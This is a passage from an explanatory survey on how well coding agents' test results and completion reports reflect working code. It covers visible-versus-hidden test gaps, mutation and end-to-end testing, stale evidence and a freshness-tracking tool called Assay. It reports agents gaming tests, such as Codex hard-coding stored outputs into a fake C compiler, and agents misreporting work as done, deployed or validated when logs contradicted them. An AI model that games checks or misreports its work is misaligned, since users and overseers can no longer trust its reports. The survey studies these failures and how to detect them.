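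The one-third figure may overstate how many patches were wrong. The developers' tests come from the same commit as their fix, so some may require details that a different but valid fix lacks. The bugs are also a small, selected group. But the concern about relying on one crashing input persists with newer models. *PatchBench* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's Codex, passed 97.3% of the 300 tasks in another security benchmark, SEC-bench. It cautions that a passing patch may merely suppress the crash or break harmless functions, and that agents may have memorised fixes for public bugs.

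### When the agent can see the tests

In ordinary work, an agent can usually run the tests and revise its code until they pass. This helps, but it can raise the test score faster than it improves the code. Le and colleagues observed this with 62 bugs in Go projects. When they showed the agent the short program that triggered each bug, the share of crashes it stopped rose from 69.4% to 95.2%, but the share of patches that passed the developer's tests rose only from 41.9% to 48.4%.

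*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference on 30 larger tasks, from a small data parser to an operating-system kernel. The agent received a written specification and a set of visible tests, most of which covered one feature at a time. A second set, hidden from the agent, combined the same features as a user would. For a database, the visible tests might check separately whether it can join two tables, group rows and filter the groups, while a hidden test would do all three in one query. The specification required these combinations, and a reference program for each task passed both sets.

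The agents included Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex (released in December 2025), Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 (from early 2026), and several open-weight models running in OpenCode. Nearly all scored close to perfect on the visible tests, but their scores on the hidden tests varied widely. Claude Code's hidden score averaged roughly 43 to 48 percentage points below its visible score.

The gap tended to be larger for larger programs. Zhao and colleagues found that the 90th percentile of the gap rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in code size, though size explained only part of the variation (R² = 0.21). The largest gap was 21 points among tasks whose reference program had fewer than 10,000 lines, and 100 points among those with more than 25,000.

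One of the generated databases passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones, though there was no attempt to cheat. It handled each type of query in separate code. Each feature worked on its own, but the code that grouped rows couldn't find columns from a joined table because the two parts did not share the necessary information.

Deliberate exploits were rare. In one extreme case, Codex was asked to write a C compiler. It ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and saved their outputs in a 2,900-line table. Its "compiler" then looked up each program in the table and produced the stored answer, which passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search process had already found a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. It discarded that version for the table because it kept whichever version scored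 higher on the visible tests.

Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap "reward hacking", a term for scoring well on a measure without achieving its purpose. The term is too broad for what the agents did, because combining features is harder than building them separately, and a gap can also reflect a lack of skill. When the researchers added tests of combined features to the visible set, the gap for one database task fell from 35 to 9 points, but for the C compiler it grew by 25 points. The agents also worked in a loop that repeatedly selected for the visible score, which creates more pressure to raise that score than a typical session does. Whatever the cause of the gap, passing feature tests does not establish that the product works.

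Even a large test suite can leave out a whole category of behaviour. The same paper examined a 186,000-line C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written in a separate project. The compiler passed a respected suite of more than 900 programs, but all of them were valid C, so the suite never tested whether it rejected invalid programs. On the benchmark's hidden tests, the compiler scored 83.3%, and almost all of its failures involved invalid programs. For example, it accepted a call with three values to a function that takes two, where a correct compiler reports an error.

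An agent can also pass the tests with code other than what the user asked for. In *Building to the Test* (2026), the task was to deliver a software library. Agents with access to the tests put the tested behaviour directly into a throwaway demonstration program and left the library unused or missing. A user who saw only the test result would not know whether the library or the demonstration program had passed.

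### When one agent writes both the code and the tests

A test is more informative if its expected result comes from somewhere other than the code. When a developer writes the test and an agent writes the code, they have to interpret the requirement the same way for the test to pass. If the same agent writes both, it can repeat its misreading of the requirement in the test. In the wholesaler's application from the earlier example, the Export button should download "the orders on screen". Suppose the page shows 50 orders at a time, and the user wants every order that matches the current filter. An agent that takes the phrase literally will export 50 rows and write a test that expects 50 rows, so the test will pass even though the export leaves out matching orders on other pages.

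Some tests hardly check anything. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) describes research by Chen and colleagues on the tests that agents wrote while working on SWE-bench problems. The agents wrote tests about as often on problems they failed to solve as on those they solved. Many of the tests displayed what the code was doing without comparing it with a required result. Telling agents to write more or fewer tests made no significant difference to the outcome. The number of tests in a work report is therefore a poor guide to how well the agent checked its work.

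Deliberately breaking the code is a more direct way to assess a test. *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research* (2026) recommends this especially when one agent writes the code and the tests and judges the result. The developer makes a small change, such as turning a "less than" sign into a "greater than" sign, and runs the tests again, at least one of which should now fail. This is called mutation testing, and each altered version is a mutant. For the CSV export, a developer could remove the line that puts quotation marks around customer names. If all six unit tests still passed, none of them would be checking that names containing commas are exported correctly. A mutant that passes every test does not always reveal a weak test, because some changes leave the program's behaviour the same.

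By this measure, agents' tests can be better than human-written ones. In *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests* (2026), Claude's tests detected 75.2% of mutants, Cursor's 64.7% and Codex's 54.6%, compared with 56.6% for human-written tests. On average, the three agents' tests scored 8.3 percentage points higher than the human-written tests (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 13.7).

This answers the objection that agents' tests are generally too weak to detect broken code, but the code and its tests can still share a misreading. Mutation testing treats the existing code as correct and measures whether the tests fail when that code is changed. The test that expects 50 exported orders would fail on a mutant that exported 49, and this would count in the test's favor even if 50 is the wrong number.

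Developers' experience is also mixed. One practitioner in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* finds agents weak at writing tests. Another advises asking for tests in the same session that produced the feature, because the model almost always finds problems that way. Both can be right. Writing a test makes the agent run its code and see the result, which can expose a bug even if the agent's understanding is imperfect. After those bugs are fixed, the passing tests still depend on the agent's own reading of the task. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests* (2026) found that agents are more likely than other authors to use mocks, which is another reason for caution.

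A work report is more useful if it includes who wrote the tests and when. "All 12 tests pass" is stronger evidence if eight of them existed before the task and the user wrote the other four. If the agent wrote all 12 after finishing the code, the user should at least read the tests' expected values.

### Correct code that fails its tests

Tests can also fail code that does what the user asked. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports an audit of 138 problems from the benchmark that METR had used. OpenAI's 2025 model o3 had not solved these problems consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in the tests or the problem description in 59.4% of cases.

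In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required a particular implementation that the description did not mention. One task was to make a tool include Python's type information in its diagrams. The tests tried to import a function named get_annotation, which the original developer had written. A solution that did the same work in a function with a different name failed before any test of its behaviour could run.

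Another 18.8% had tests for features the description did not request. One such task came from a pull request that fixed three problems in a mathematical function, but its description mentioned only one. Models often fixed that problem correctly and then failed the tests for the other two.

The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI audited, and corresponds to about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, or 16%. It can't be extended to the whole benchmark because OpenAI chose problems that its model often failed, and a faulty test is one reason for repeated failure. METR's maintainers reviewed a small number of contributions that had failed the tests and found a valid one for only 1 of 27 issues. This is compatible with OpenAI's result, since OpenAI looked where bad tests were most likely to be.

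OpenAI then recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but it had similar defects, and OpenAI withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. Some tests were too strict, while others covered so little of the requested feature that an incomplete solution could pass. Human reviewers chose low coverage as the most common problem for 9.4% of the benchmark.

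A failure may be recorded even when the tests never ran. In one case from Le and colleagues, an agent correctly fixed a web framework and expanded an existing test to cover the fix. The original developers had also changed that test file. Because the edits conflicted, the evaluation software could not add the developers' tests, but it still recorded the patch as failed. Le and colleagues now restore the affected test files before adding the developers' tests. A coding agent can help its user recognise such false failures by reporting the failing test's name and error message. If the message is that the function get_annotation doesn't exist, the user can decide whether the code or the test needs to change.

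## What do an end-to-end run and a check in the real environment add?

An end-to-end run uses the assembled program as its users will, in a browser for a website or in the host program for a plugin. If other programs will call the code, the run sends the requests they would send. In *Vibe Code Bench* (2026), a benchmark of complete web applications, a browser agent opens each application in a fresh session, carries out written user workflows and checks what the page shows. An application's score is the share of workflows that pass.

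*GameEngineBench* (La, Jo and colleagues, 2026) uses a character's health in an online game to explain what an end-to-end run adds to smaller tests. A unit test can check the damage calculation. An integration test can put the character in a simulated world and check that a hit lowers its health. Only a run with a server and a second connected player can show that the new value reaches the other player's screen.

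A mock removes this kind of connection from the test. *LLM-based Low-Level Integration Test Generation for Java* (2026) gives an example from a library that writes XML files. The calling code has to set an element's name before it starts writing, or the program stops with an error. A test with mocks can bypass such rules, so it can pass even if the real components would not work together.

A check in the real environment can also expose deployment faults that an end-to-end run on a laptop may miss. In *VISTA* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build applications from visual designs, 2.9% of the mobile deliveries whose server side was evaluated had an empty folder in place of the script that sets up the database. Such an application might run normally on a developer's machine that already has a database.

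### Three claims that needed a different check

In one case from Yang and colleagues, a user needed to stop a plugin for the coding tool OpenCode from hanging at startup. The agent rebuilt the plugin and ran its initialisation separately, with a mock client in place of OpenCode's real services. The initialisation took 19 milliseconds, and the agent reported that the plugin "should start normally". The user tried again immediately, and the plugin still hung.

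To expose the problem, the agent had to start OpenCode with the rebuilt plugin installed and see whether it became ready. The check also needed a time limit, because a program that hangs never returns an exit code. If the agent could not start OpenCode, it could have reported the 19-millisecond result, mentioned the mock client and said that startup in OpenCode was unchecked. Yang and colleagues propose a similar correction.

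Checking a real running system isn't enough if the check doesn't access it the way users do. In the search-limit case described earlier, a unit test of the new default of 20,000 would have passed. A direct request to the service would probably have passed too, as long as it didn't specify a number of results. But the page always requested 100 results, so the new default never applied there.

To find the fault, the agent needed to refresh the page and search again, as it had told the user to do. The search also had to match more than 100 serious findings, because with 40 in the database, the page would have shown all of them under either limit. The agent could also have found the fault in the browser's record of network requests, since both the ordinary search and the refresh sent "pageSize=100".

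One agent reported "Done" after 225 tests passed, but it had pushed its changes to a new branch in the main repository. The user wanted them in an existing pull request, which tracked a branch in a contributor's fork (a separate copy of the repository). Running the program would not have revealed the mistake because the code's behavior doesn't depend on which branch it was pushed to.

The user noticed that the pull request still showed conflicts. The agent then tried pushing to the expected branch name, but the pull request's latest commit did not change. Eventually it found the mistake and pushed to the fork. It then read the pull request and confirmed that it pointed to the new commit and had no conflicts. The agent could have made this check before its first report. Because the work had to reach the pull request, reading its state served the same purpose as a production check on a deployed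 service.

### How much full runs find that smaller tests miss

La and colleagues scored the same submissions with unit, integration and end-to-end tests. Eleven combinations of model and harness each attempted 110 tasks, which involved writing missing features in existing Unreal Engine 5 game projects. The researchers added hidden tests after the agents finished. Only 24 of the 1,210 submissions failed to compile.

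Of the 493 submissions that passed every unit and integration test, 209 (42.4%) failed at least one end-to-end test. Without the end-to-end tests, each combination's success rate would have been 12.7 to 20.9 percentage points higher. One task was to write the cycle of rounds and pauses for a cooperative survival game. Five submissions passed nine of the ten tests, but none passed the test that played a two-round match over a network.

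On tasks with integration tests, 69 of 269 submissions (25.7%) passed the smaller tests but failed an end-to-end test, compared with 140 of 224 (62.5%) on tasks without them. A project with good integration tests therefore probably has less to gain from an end-to-end run, although the two groups of tasks may also differ in difficulty.

The comparison also depends on the kind of fault. La and colleagues planted single faults in correct solutions. Of the 67 faults in how the server and players' machines share information, unit tests caught none, integration tests 11.9% and end-to-end tests 85.1%. The end-to-end tests caught 55 faults that no unit or integration test did. For faults inside a single function, integration tests caught 50.7% and end-to-end tests 42.0%. The end-to-end tests were not meant to repeat the others, because each requirement was tested at the lowest level where it could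 be fully observed.

These rates may be higher than in ordinary work. The agents were told not to run the game editor or its automated tests, so they had only the compiler's feedback. Networked games also have more connections that can fail than something like a CSV export.

Web applications show a similar pattern. Nukrai, Alon and colleagues (2026), in *EvoWeb*, gave agents ten successive requests for each of 32 applications. After each request, they recorded whether the build failed and whether the page raised a runtime error, and a browser agent tested the features. The results for four Claude models were:

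| Model | Requests with a failed build | Requests with a runtime error | Browser tests failed outright |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 0.5% | 8.4% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.1% | 3.0% | 13.4% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.4% | 3.5% | 15.1% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 1.6% | 7.4% | 33.1% |

The first two columns count requests and the last counts tests, so they can't be compared directly. Build and runtime errors account for only 2.2% of Fable 5's failed tests. More often, something was missing from the page, a value was wrong, or a button did nothing. With Haiku 4.5, pages often kept separate copies of the data, so a record added on one page never appeared on another. An agent that only checked that the application started and the page loaded without errors would have missed most of these faults.

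The browser agent makes mistakes too. In an earlier benchmark that used the same testing method, agreement with human judges was 86% to 94%. Nukrai and colleagues used a stronger model, but an error rate of even a few percent would matter for a figure as low as 8.4%.

A single fault can make an application unusable even when its parts work. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a Slack-style chat application that had passed automated checks of its server and message protocol. A browser agent then found that users could not get past the registration window.

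### Giving agents the means to run these checks

An agent can check a running application only if it can start and observe it. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes how a team at OpenAI made this possible for an internal product in which Codex wrote all the code. Agents were producing changes faster than people could test them, so the team gave Codex direct access to the application.

Each change has its own working copy of the repository, and Codex can start the application from that copy, so one agent's test doesn't run on another agent's version. Codex uses Chrome's developer tools to move through pages, take screenshots and read a structured list of the elements on a page. Each copy also has temporary logs, metrics such as response times, and traces that record how long each step of an operation took.

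To check a change, Codex records the page's state, triggers the relevant action and records the state again. It also reads the events the browser reported in between. If something is wrong, it edits the code, restarts the application and repeats the action. For a reported bug, Codex can record one video of the failure and another after the fix. The first video is useful evidence because it shows that the check could detect the bug.

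Logs and metrics can verify claims that a screenshot cannot. One of Lopopolo's examples is an instruction to ensure that a service starts in under 800 milliseconds. Measuring startup time in a real OpenCode run would have exposed the hanging plugin.

This is OpenAI's account of its own product, and it gives no counts of the faults that the checks caught or missed. Lopopolo cautions that the agents' ability to complete a feature from start to finish depends heavily on this repository's tools and structure, and may not carry over to others without similar investment.

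*Your coding agent should watch its own work run* describes a simpler setup that a single developer can build, using Claude Code with a plugin for Playwright, a browser automation tool. The developer names the workflows that matter for a change, and the agent goes through each one and takes a screenshot at every step. This can reveal a component that passes its tests but never appears on any page, or a form whose server code still uses a field's old name. But the agent can find and click the wrong submit button.

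*From Runnable to Shippable* (2026) measured the reliability of one such browser-testing agent. The agent correctly rejected the application in all 20 evaluations of broken versions, but it also rejected it in 5 of 20 evaluations of correct versions. For instance, one test required clicking a calculator's "add" button, and the agent searched for the word "Add" when the button was labelled "+". The result on broken versions is encouraging, but an agent that missed 10% of faults would still catch 20 out of 20 about one time in eight. Anthropic's evaluator agent, described earlier, missed faults in deeply nested features.

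Access to a browser also doesn't determine what the agent tests. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), agents ran tests for 97% of requests, but submissions that followed a passing run failed the request's hidden requirements almost as often as submissions overall (8.3% against 8.6%). The published shares imply a rate of about 9% for submissions without a passing run, which is still less than one percentage point higher. The agents mostly tested what they had written. A browser check can have the same weakness unless the agent, or preferably the user, takes its steps from the original request.

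### What a successful run leaves open

A successful run shows that one sequence of actions worked with particular data on a particular system, but other parts of the application may not work. *VISTA* found that 90.1% of the scored web applications had at least one control that did not respond to an automated probe. In *WebGameBench* (2026), where agents build browser games, the best configuration produced a usable game 76.9% of the time but an excellent one only 20.2%. A player can finish a round even if the game lacks some features the specification required.

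Unusual inputs need to be tested in separate runs. *JoyFrontBench* (2026) describes a financial dashboard that scored 90.48% on its tasks but failed in its core workflow. When someone entered a negative amount for a transfer, the dashboard silently made it positive and continued to the confirmation step. An ordinary transfer could not have revealed this fault, but it would have revealed that the budget view did not update afterwards. Of the unsuccessful runs analysed in the benchmark, 32.3% had scored at least 90%, so a run can complete most steps successfully and still fail in a way that matters to the user.

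Load and concurrency (several operations happening at the same time) also require deliberate tests. The chat application in Desai and colleagues' benchmark must run on three server processes. Messages in a channel must share one numbered sequence without gaps, even when people write through different servers at once. If one server crashes, the other two must keep running. An agent that opens a single browser and sends a message tests neither requirement. For another task, translating a blog application into a different programming language, the benchmark replays 2,000 requests and then has 30 clients use the application simultaneously.

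Permissions are easy to overlook because the important test is a request that the system should refuse. A file-storage service in the same benchmark has to reject a customer's request for another customer's files, and a successful upload and download from one account cannot show that it does. In the wholesaler's application, an agent that exported the March orders from a staff account would still need to try the download address from an account that isn't allowed to see them.

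A result on one machine may not hold on another. In a case from Yang and colleagues, an agent reported that it had pushed a fix for a Rust project whose build check was failing on Windows. The user replied after further attempts that the check was "still failing in CI" and offered to move the session to a Windows machine. A successful build on a Mac or a Linux server would not have shown that the project built on Windows.

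Other faults appear only later, when part of the system fails or the data grows. Desai and colleagues' benchmark includes a payments service that must resend a notification if the receiving server returns an error or takes too long to respond. If the first attempt succeeds, the resending code never runs. An agent can test that code by simulating an outage, but no single run covers every failure that might occur over the following year.

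### When a lower level is the right place to stop

A production check can take little effort and do no harm if it only reads data. The developer who used Playwright also describes repairing a sitemap, the file that lists a site's pages for search engines. After the repaired version went live, an agent downloaded the sitemap, the instructions for search engines and a sample article from each site. These requests changed nothing, and a local copy could not have shown what the live sites were serving.

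Checks that change something are riskier. Testing a refund on a live shop moves real money, and testing a cancellation cancels someone's order. A dedicated test account can sometimes contain the effects. When it can't, staging with the payment provider's test mode is usually the highest suitable level. Heavy load tests and deliberate server crashes could interrupt the service for users, so staging is usually the highest suitable level for them too.

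An agent without production access should not look for another way in just to reach a higher evidence level. The developer's agent pauses and asks for help when it meets a two-factor login or a captcha, which the developer considers correct behaviour. The developer lets the agent read and observe without approval but restricts actions that write. Yang and colleagues recommend that a responsible person keep authority over deployment and security decisions.

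The extra check sometimes takes more effort than it is worth. An agent that corrects a spelling mistake in a code comment doesn't need to operate the live site. Automated browser tests also need upkeep, because page layouts and test data change. The developer automates browser checks that recur, uses one-off agent sessions for individual changes, and keeps the permanent test suites at the unit and integration level.

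An agent can stop testing early and still report honestly if it claims only what its tests showed. If the wholesaler's agent has tested a refund on staging, it can report that result, say that nobody has tried the refund on the live site, and leave the first real refund to an employee who is authorised to issue one.

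## Does a test result still apply after the code changes?

If an agent edits the code after a successful check, the transcript still shows the pass, but the final version may never have passed a check. Stale evidence is a check result obtained before a change that could alter that result. It is easy to overlook because the check did produce that result.

### Real results for the wrong version

In one case from Yang and colleagues, an agent pushed a fix for a live service and reported that production was "deployed and healthy". The deployment had returned a healthy result, but for an older commit. Later checks showed that the old process was still running and the new build had not started. The evidence came from the real environment, the highest of the five levels, but it did not support the claim because it applied to the older code. A reviewer who accepted it might have relied on a fix that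 was not yet running.

In another case, an agent pushed a fix for a project's release workflow to a pull request's branch and reported that it was "already on that PR". The pull request had merged more than an hour before the agent created the fix, so the merged code did not include it. The agent could have discovered this by comparing the merge time with the time of its own commit.

In 12 of the 339 claims that Yang and colleagues classified (3.5%), the agent wrongly credited work or a result from one state of the code to another. Stale test results are probably more common than that, because the 339 include only claims that a user challenged.

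In two small samples of agents' "tests pass" claims, most of the unsupported claims examined relied on a stale test run, meaning one from before the last edit. *Tests bestanden?* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German article on checking agents' test reports, summarises both samples. A team compared 357 claims from 150 of its own Claude Code sessions with the session logs and found no matching test run for 80 of them. It examined 36 of those more closely, and 32 relied on a stale run. A developer who checked 101 claims from his own sessions judged that 35 were untrue when the agent made them, 34 because of stale runs. The samples cover only one team and one developer, and AI subagents classified the developer's claims. The tests might also have passed if the agents had rerun them on the final code.

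A user can often detect a stale run by looking in the transcript for an edit after the last test command. Cornelißen also recommends giving the agent a standing instruction to rerun the tests after its final change, and checking that CI passed on the exact commit about to be merged.

### Reports about code that never ran

*AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, October 2026) shows how such claims arise in longer tasks. The benchmark tests coding agents on building and improving other AI agents. In the Creation tasks, the coding agents started from an empty workspace, and in the Optimization tasks, they tried to raise a working agent's score. Five models, all running in Codex, each attempted ten Creation tasks and five Optimization tasks.

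The researchers compared the final reports with the agents' transcripts, the delivered files and the feedback the agents received during development. They counted a report as "unsupported" only if these records contradicted it. If a delivered program later failed a hidden test, that alone did not count against the report.

| | Creation | Optimization | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 50 | 25 | 75 |
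| Runs with a final report | 42 | 19 | 61 |
| Reports asserting completion | 23 | 17 | 40 |
| Contradicted reports among these | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| Reports admitting partial completion or failure | 19 | 2 | 21 |
| Contradicted reports among these | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The records thus contradicted 9 of the 40 reports that claimed completion (22.5%). In four of the six Creation cases, the agent said that code, or a path through it, worked when it had never run in its final form. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that the final version of its bug-repair program produced the required reports for both practice cases, but the delivered file differed from every version the agent had run.

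The other two Creation reports contradicted feedback or audits that the agent had already seen. Qwen3.6 said its web-research program was complete and validated and that every citation resolved. One round earlier, the automatic judge had given both practice cases 5 points out of 100 and found no matching citations. An instruction to rerun the tests would not have prevented that claim, because the agent already had a recent result and reported the opposite.

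None of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure was contradicted. About five would have been if they were contradicted at the same rate as completion claims. Some difference is expected, because an agent that admits a failure usually claims less and has fewer ways to be wrong. The reports also come from only five models, and AI tools proposed the labels before the researchers reviewed them. Still, a user of these agents would have had more reason to recheck an unqualified "complete" than an admitted gap.

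Evidence can also come from a later version than the one delivered. In one Optimization task, the evaluation kept GPT-5.5's third version because it had scored 40 during development, while later versions scored 20 and 30. The agent's final report nevertheless described safer file writing and better input handling, which it had added in the fourth round. In the delivered version, the file it had changed in that round was still identical to the original. Anyone who restores an earlier version should therefore check which claims in the agent's report still apply.

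### Assay: recording what a result depends on

Rerunning every test after every edit would prevent stale results, but it can be slow in a large project, and most edits affect only part of the code. In *Assay*, Tiwari, Vass and Singh (2026) describe a tool that records which code each result depends on and marks the result as stale when any of that code changes.

The tool relies on hashes, which are short strings computed from data of any length. The same data always produces the same hash, and different pieces of data almost never share one, so comparing two hashes quickly shows whether the data has changed.

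Assay divides a project into modules, which are directories of source files. To compute a module's *content hash*, it hashes each file, lists the file paths and their hashes in a fixed order, and hashes the list. With H as the hash function, the content hash of module m is:

h(m) = H(sorted list of path and H(content), for every file in m)

If a file in one module imports code from another module, the first module depends on the second. A module's *dependency cone* is the module itself and everything it imports, directly or through other modules.

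Assay then computes a *cone hash* for every module, beginning with the modules that import nothing. It hashes each module's content hash together with the cone hashes of the modules it imports directly. In slightly simplified notation, if m imports d₁ to dₖ:

cone(m) = H(h(m), cone(d₁), …, cone(dₖ))

Each cone hash incorporates the hashes below it, so it reflects the whole cone. This structure is called a Merkle tree, and Git uses it too. Modules that import one another in a circle have no starting point for hashing, so Assay treats them as one unit with a shared cone hash.

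When an agent makes a claim, such as that the tests pass, Assay creates a *claim record*. The record contains the claim, the claimant's identity and role, the time, the modules the claim covers, a hash of each module at that time, the scope of the binding, and the evidence. The evidence includes the command, its exit code, a hash of the full output and, if Assay recognises the test program, the number of tests that ran. Assay takes these details from the run, not from the agent's description. If the command fails, Assay keeps the record as a failed claim.

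A claim is *fresh* only while the current cone hash of every module it covers matches the recorded one. Otherwise, it is stale.

### An example with three modules

Suppose a project has three modules. The module app imports core, and util imports neither of the other two. An agent tests app and util, and both pass. If a₁, c₁ and u₁ are the content hashes of app, core and util, the cone hashes are:

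- core: K₁ = H(c₁)
- app: A₁ = H(a₁, K₁)
- util: U₁ = H(u₁)

The claim record for app contains A₁, and the one for util contains U₁. The agent now edits core, which changes core's content hash to c₂ and its cone hash to K₂. The files in app haven't changed, but app's cone hash is now H(a₁, K₂), which differs from A₁, so its test result is stale. The cone hash of util is still U₁, so its test result is still fresh.

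Assay could have compared other hashes. The table shows what would happen to the two results if it bound them to the module's own content hash or to a hash of the whole repository:

| Result bound to | Result for app | Result for util | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The module's own files | Fresh | Fresh | Nobody retests app, although code it uses has changed |
| The whole repository | Stale | Stale | The agent retests util unnecessarily |
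| The dependency cone | Stale | Fresh | The agent retests only app |

A commit identifier works much like the repository hash, since every commit gets a new identifier, even if it only corrects the documentation. A team that accepts evidence only for the exact commit, as Pang and colleagues do, therefore avoids stale results but may repeat many checks that the change could not have affected.

### Why the cone hash marks the right results

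Tiwari and colleagues sketch proofs of two properties of this rule, assuming that no two different inputs share a hash. The first is soundness, which means that if any module in a claim's cone changes, the claim becomes stale. Changing a module changes its content hash and therefore its cone hash. The cone hash of each module that imports it is computed partly from that cone hash, so it changes too, and so on up to the module that the claim covers.

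An edit could also change which modules belong to the cone, for instance by making app import a fourth module. Such an edit adds or removes an import line in a module already in the cone, so it changes that module's content and the same argument applies.

The other property is minimality, which means that a claim stays fresh if nothing in its cone changes. If the files in the cone are unchanged, so are their imports, and the cone still contains the same modules with the same content. Assay computes the hash from exactly this information, so the hash stays the same.

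A claim becomes stale if and only if something in its cone has changed. "Minimal" here refers to files and imports, not behaviour. If the agent only rewords a comment in core, the program behaves as before, but the content hash changes and the result for app becomes stale. The rule identifies results that a change could have affected, and only a new test run can show whether it did.

Before editing a module, an agent can also use the dependency graph to find which modules' cone hashes will change. These are the edited module and every module that imports it, directly or indirectly. Tiwari and colleagues call this set the blast radius of the change. In the web framework FastAPI, an edit to the main package has a blast radius of 177 of the 195 modules, so an agent can expect to rerun most of the project's tests.

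### How much retesting each method requires

The researchers compared the three kinds of binding on five public projects and on Assay itself. They assumed one claim per module, treated random sets of modules as edited, and computed which claims would become stale. The table shows the averages over 100 random sets of four edited modules. Binding to the whole repository made every claim stale each time.

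| Project | Modules | Claims to re-verify, cone binding | Claims to re-verify, module binding | Needed re-verifications missed by module binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastAPI | 195 | 7.9% | 2.1% | 22.7% |
| Express | 35 | 16.6% | 11.4% | 27.8% |
| Axum | 90 | 66.3% | 4.4% | 67.6% |
| Flask | 16 | 66.7% | 25.0% | 45.7% |
| Gin | 7 | 81.9% | 57.1% | 29.3% |
| Assay itself | 5 | 87.4% | 80.0% | 7.4% |

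In the five outside projects, cone binding required between 7.9% and 81.9% of the claims to be verified again, and module binding missed between 23% and 68% of the re-verifications that were needed. How much re-verification cone binding saves depends on how the project's modules import one another. FastAPI has hundreds of small example modules that depend on one package, so a random edit usually affects few other modules. In Axum, the modules form a deep chain, and most sets of four edits affect a large part of the chain.

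The last column appears to be an average of the share missed in each trial. Module binding looks worse when all trials are counted together, because one edit to a widely imported module can affect many results. In FastAPI, cone binding flagged 7.9% of the claims and module binding only 2.1%, so module binding missed almost three quarters of the claims that cone binding flagged.

However, developers don't edit modules at random. FastAPI's main package, which almost everything else imports, had 38 commits in the 90 days before the measurement, compared with 18 for the project's tests. If agents often edit such central modules, cone binding will save less work than you would expect from the 7.9%.

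These experiments used scripts, with no language model, to select the edits and calculate the results. The figures are therefore reproducible, but they don't show whether agents with Assay would make fewer false claims or finish more tasks. The experiments also used the project's imports to define which re-verifications were needed. Cone binding uses the same imports, so it could not miss any by that definition. To find out how often it misses a result that has become wrong, researchers would have to run the tests after real edits.

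A directory is also a coarse unit. *EA-Graph* (Hsu, Chi and Everett, 2026) ties a claim to the specific values and logic that a program uses. In one example, a file lists a base rate of 0.10 and a VIP rate of 0.80. If only the VIP rate changes, the claim about base prices remains valid, but a hash of the whole file would make the claims about both base and VIP prices stale. In projects the researchers generated for testing, checking by file flagged about 88 of 96 program behaviours after an update that affected only about 17.

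Hsu and colleagues tested their method by having language models decide which earlier claims still held after an update. Each model was tested with claims tied to specific values, with ordinary written notes, and with no record of earlier work. Haiku, a smaller Claude model, did better with the tied claims than with either alternative in all seven test projects (p = 0.0156 for each comparison). The larger Sonnet model scored perfectly with the tied claims but often did so without them too, so the comparison was inconclusive. The method may therefore help weaker models most, though this evidence comes from only seven artificial projects.

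### Blocking a merge that relies on stale results

Assay can enforce its freshness rule through a merge gate, a program that controls which changes enter the shared code. The gate first sets how much evidence a change needs, based on the size of the change's blast radius and the risk of the modules in it. A module counts as riskier if developers change it often or many other modules import it. A small, isolated change needs only passing tests on the edited modules. A larger change needs tests across the whole blast radius. Beyond that, the gate can require a linter run, a scan for exposed passwords, a more critical review and finally a person's approval.

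For each required piece of evidence, the gate looks for a fresh, signed claim record that is based on a successful command and that someone other than its author has accepted. It also checks that the command looks like a real test program and produced output, and compares the number of tests with the number in earlier runs. If an agent deletes a failing test, the remaining tests may all pass, but the count falls and the gate blocks the merge unless a person has approved the change.

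Tiwari and colleagues tested the gate in 12 scripted scenarios on a small Python project. It admitted all three honest changes and blocked all nine that broke a rule. In one blocked change, the tests had run before the edit. In another, they covered the edited module but not the modules that depended on it. The same people designed the checks and the attacks, so the result mainly shows that the gate works as intended, not how well it would block attacks its designers had not thought of.

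The gate also cannot detect bad tests. A fresh result from the Export button's tests would satisfy it even if every test checked for 50 orders when the user wanted all the orders.

### What a code hash does not cover

The soundness argument depends on Assay finding every import. Assay parses Python with the language's own parser, but for other languages it searches the text for patterns that look like imports. Tiwari and colleagues acknowledge that this can miss modules that a program chooses at runtime and generated code. If Assay misses app's dependency on core, an edit to core will leave the result for app marked fresh when it should be stale.

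Other changes happen outside the project's files. Suppose an agent successfully exports the March orders from the wholesaler's live site. The next day, the site receives its first order from a customer whose name contains a comma. If the export doesn't put names in quotation marks, it now produces a broken file, even though the code and its hashes haven't changed. The same can happen if an administrator changes a server setting, an installed library is updated or a payment provider changes the format of its replies.

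*Knowledge as Code* (Monperrus, 2026) distinguishes between an observation and a check that can run again. The output of a single request to an outside service records how the service behaved at that moment, and the same request may return a different result tomorrow. The paper's example is a simplified radiotherapy program that stores a treatment machine's measured output as a fixed number, although the machine's output drifts over time. A test that repeats the measurement and fails if the difference reaches 2% will detect the drift, but a comparison of code hashes will not, because the code stays the same.

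For claims about live data and outside services, the time of the check therefore matters as well as the code version. Assay's claim records contain a timestamp, but the freshness rule doesn't use it. A team could add an expiry date so that, for example, a successful test of the payment provider counts for a day and then has to be run again. How long a result should last depends on how often the service changes and how much harm an outdated result could cause.

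*EA-Graph*, by Hsu and colleagues, can directly track some of the outside dependencies of a claim, such as a configuration setting or a database column, and detect when they change. If the agent can tell that a value has changed but can't access the new one, *EA-Graph* marks the claim as "unprovable" instead of guessing whether it still holds. The agent keeps the last version it verified and reports that it can't confirm the claim.

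A code hash also doesn't show which version is running. In the deployment case from Yang and colleagues, a hash of the repository would have correctly identified the new fix while the server was still running the old commit. The agent also had to compare its commit with the version the live service reported.

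## How should a report state untested paths and assumptions?

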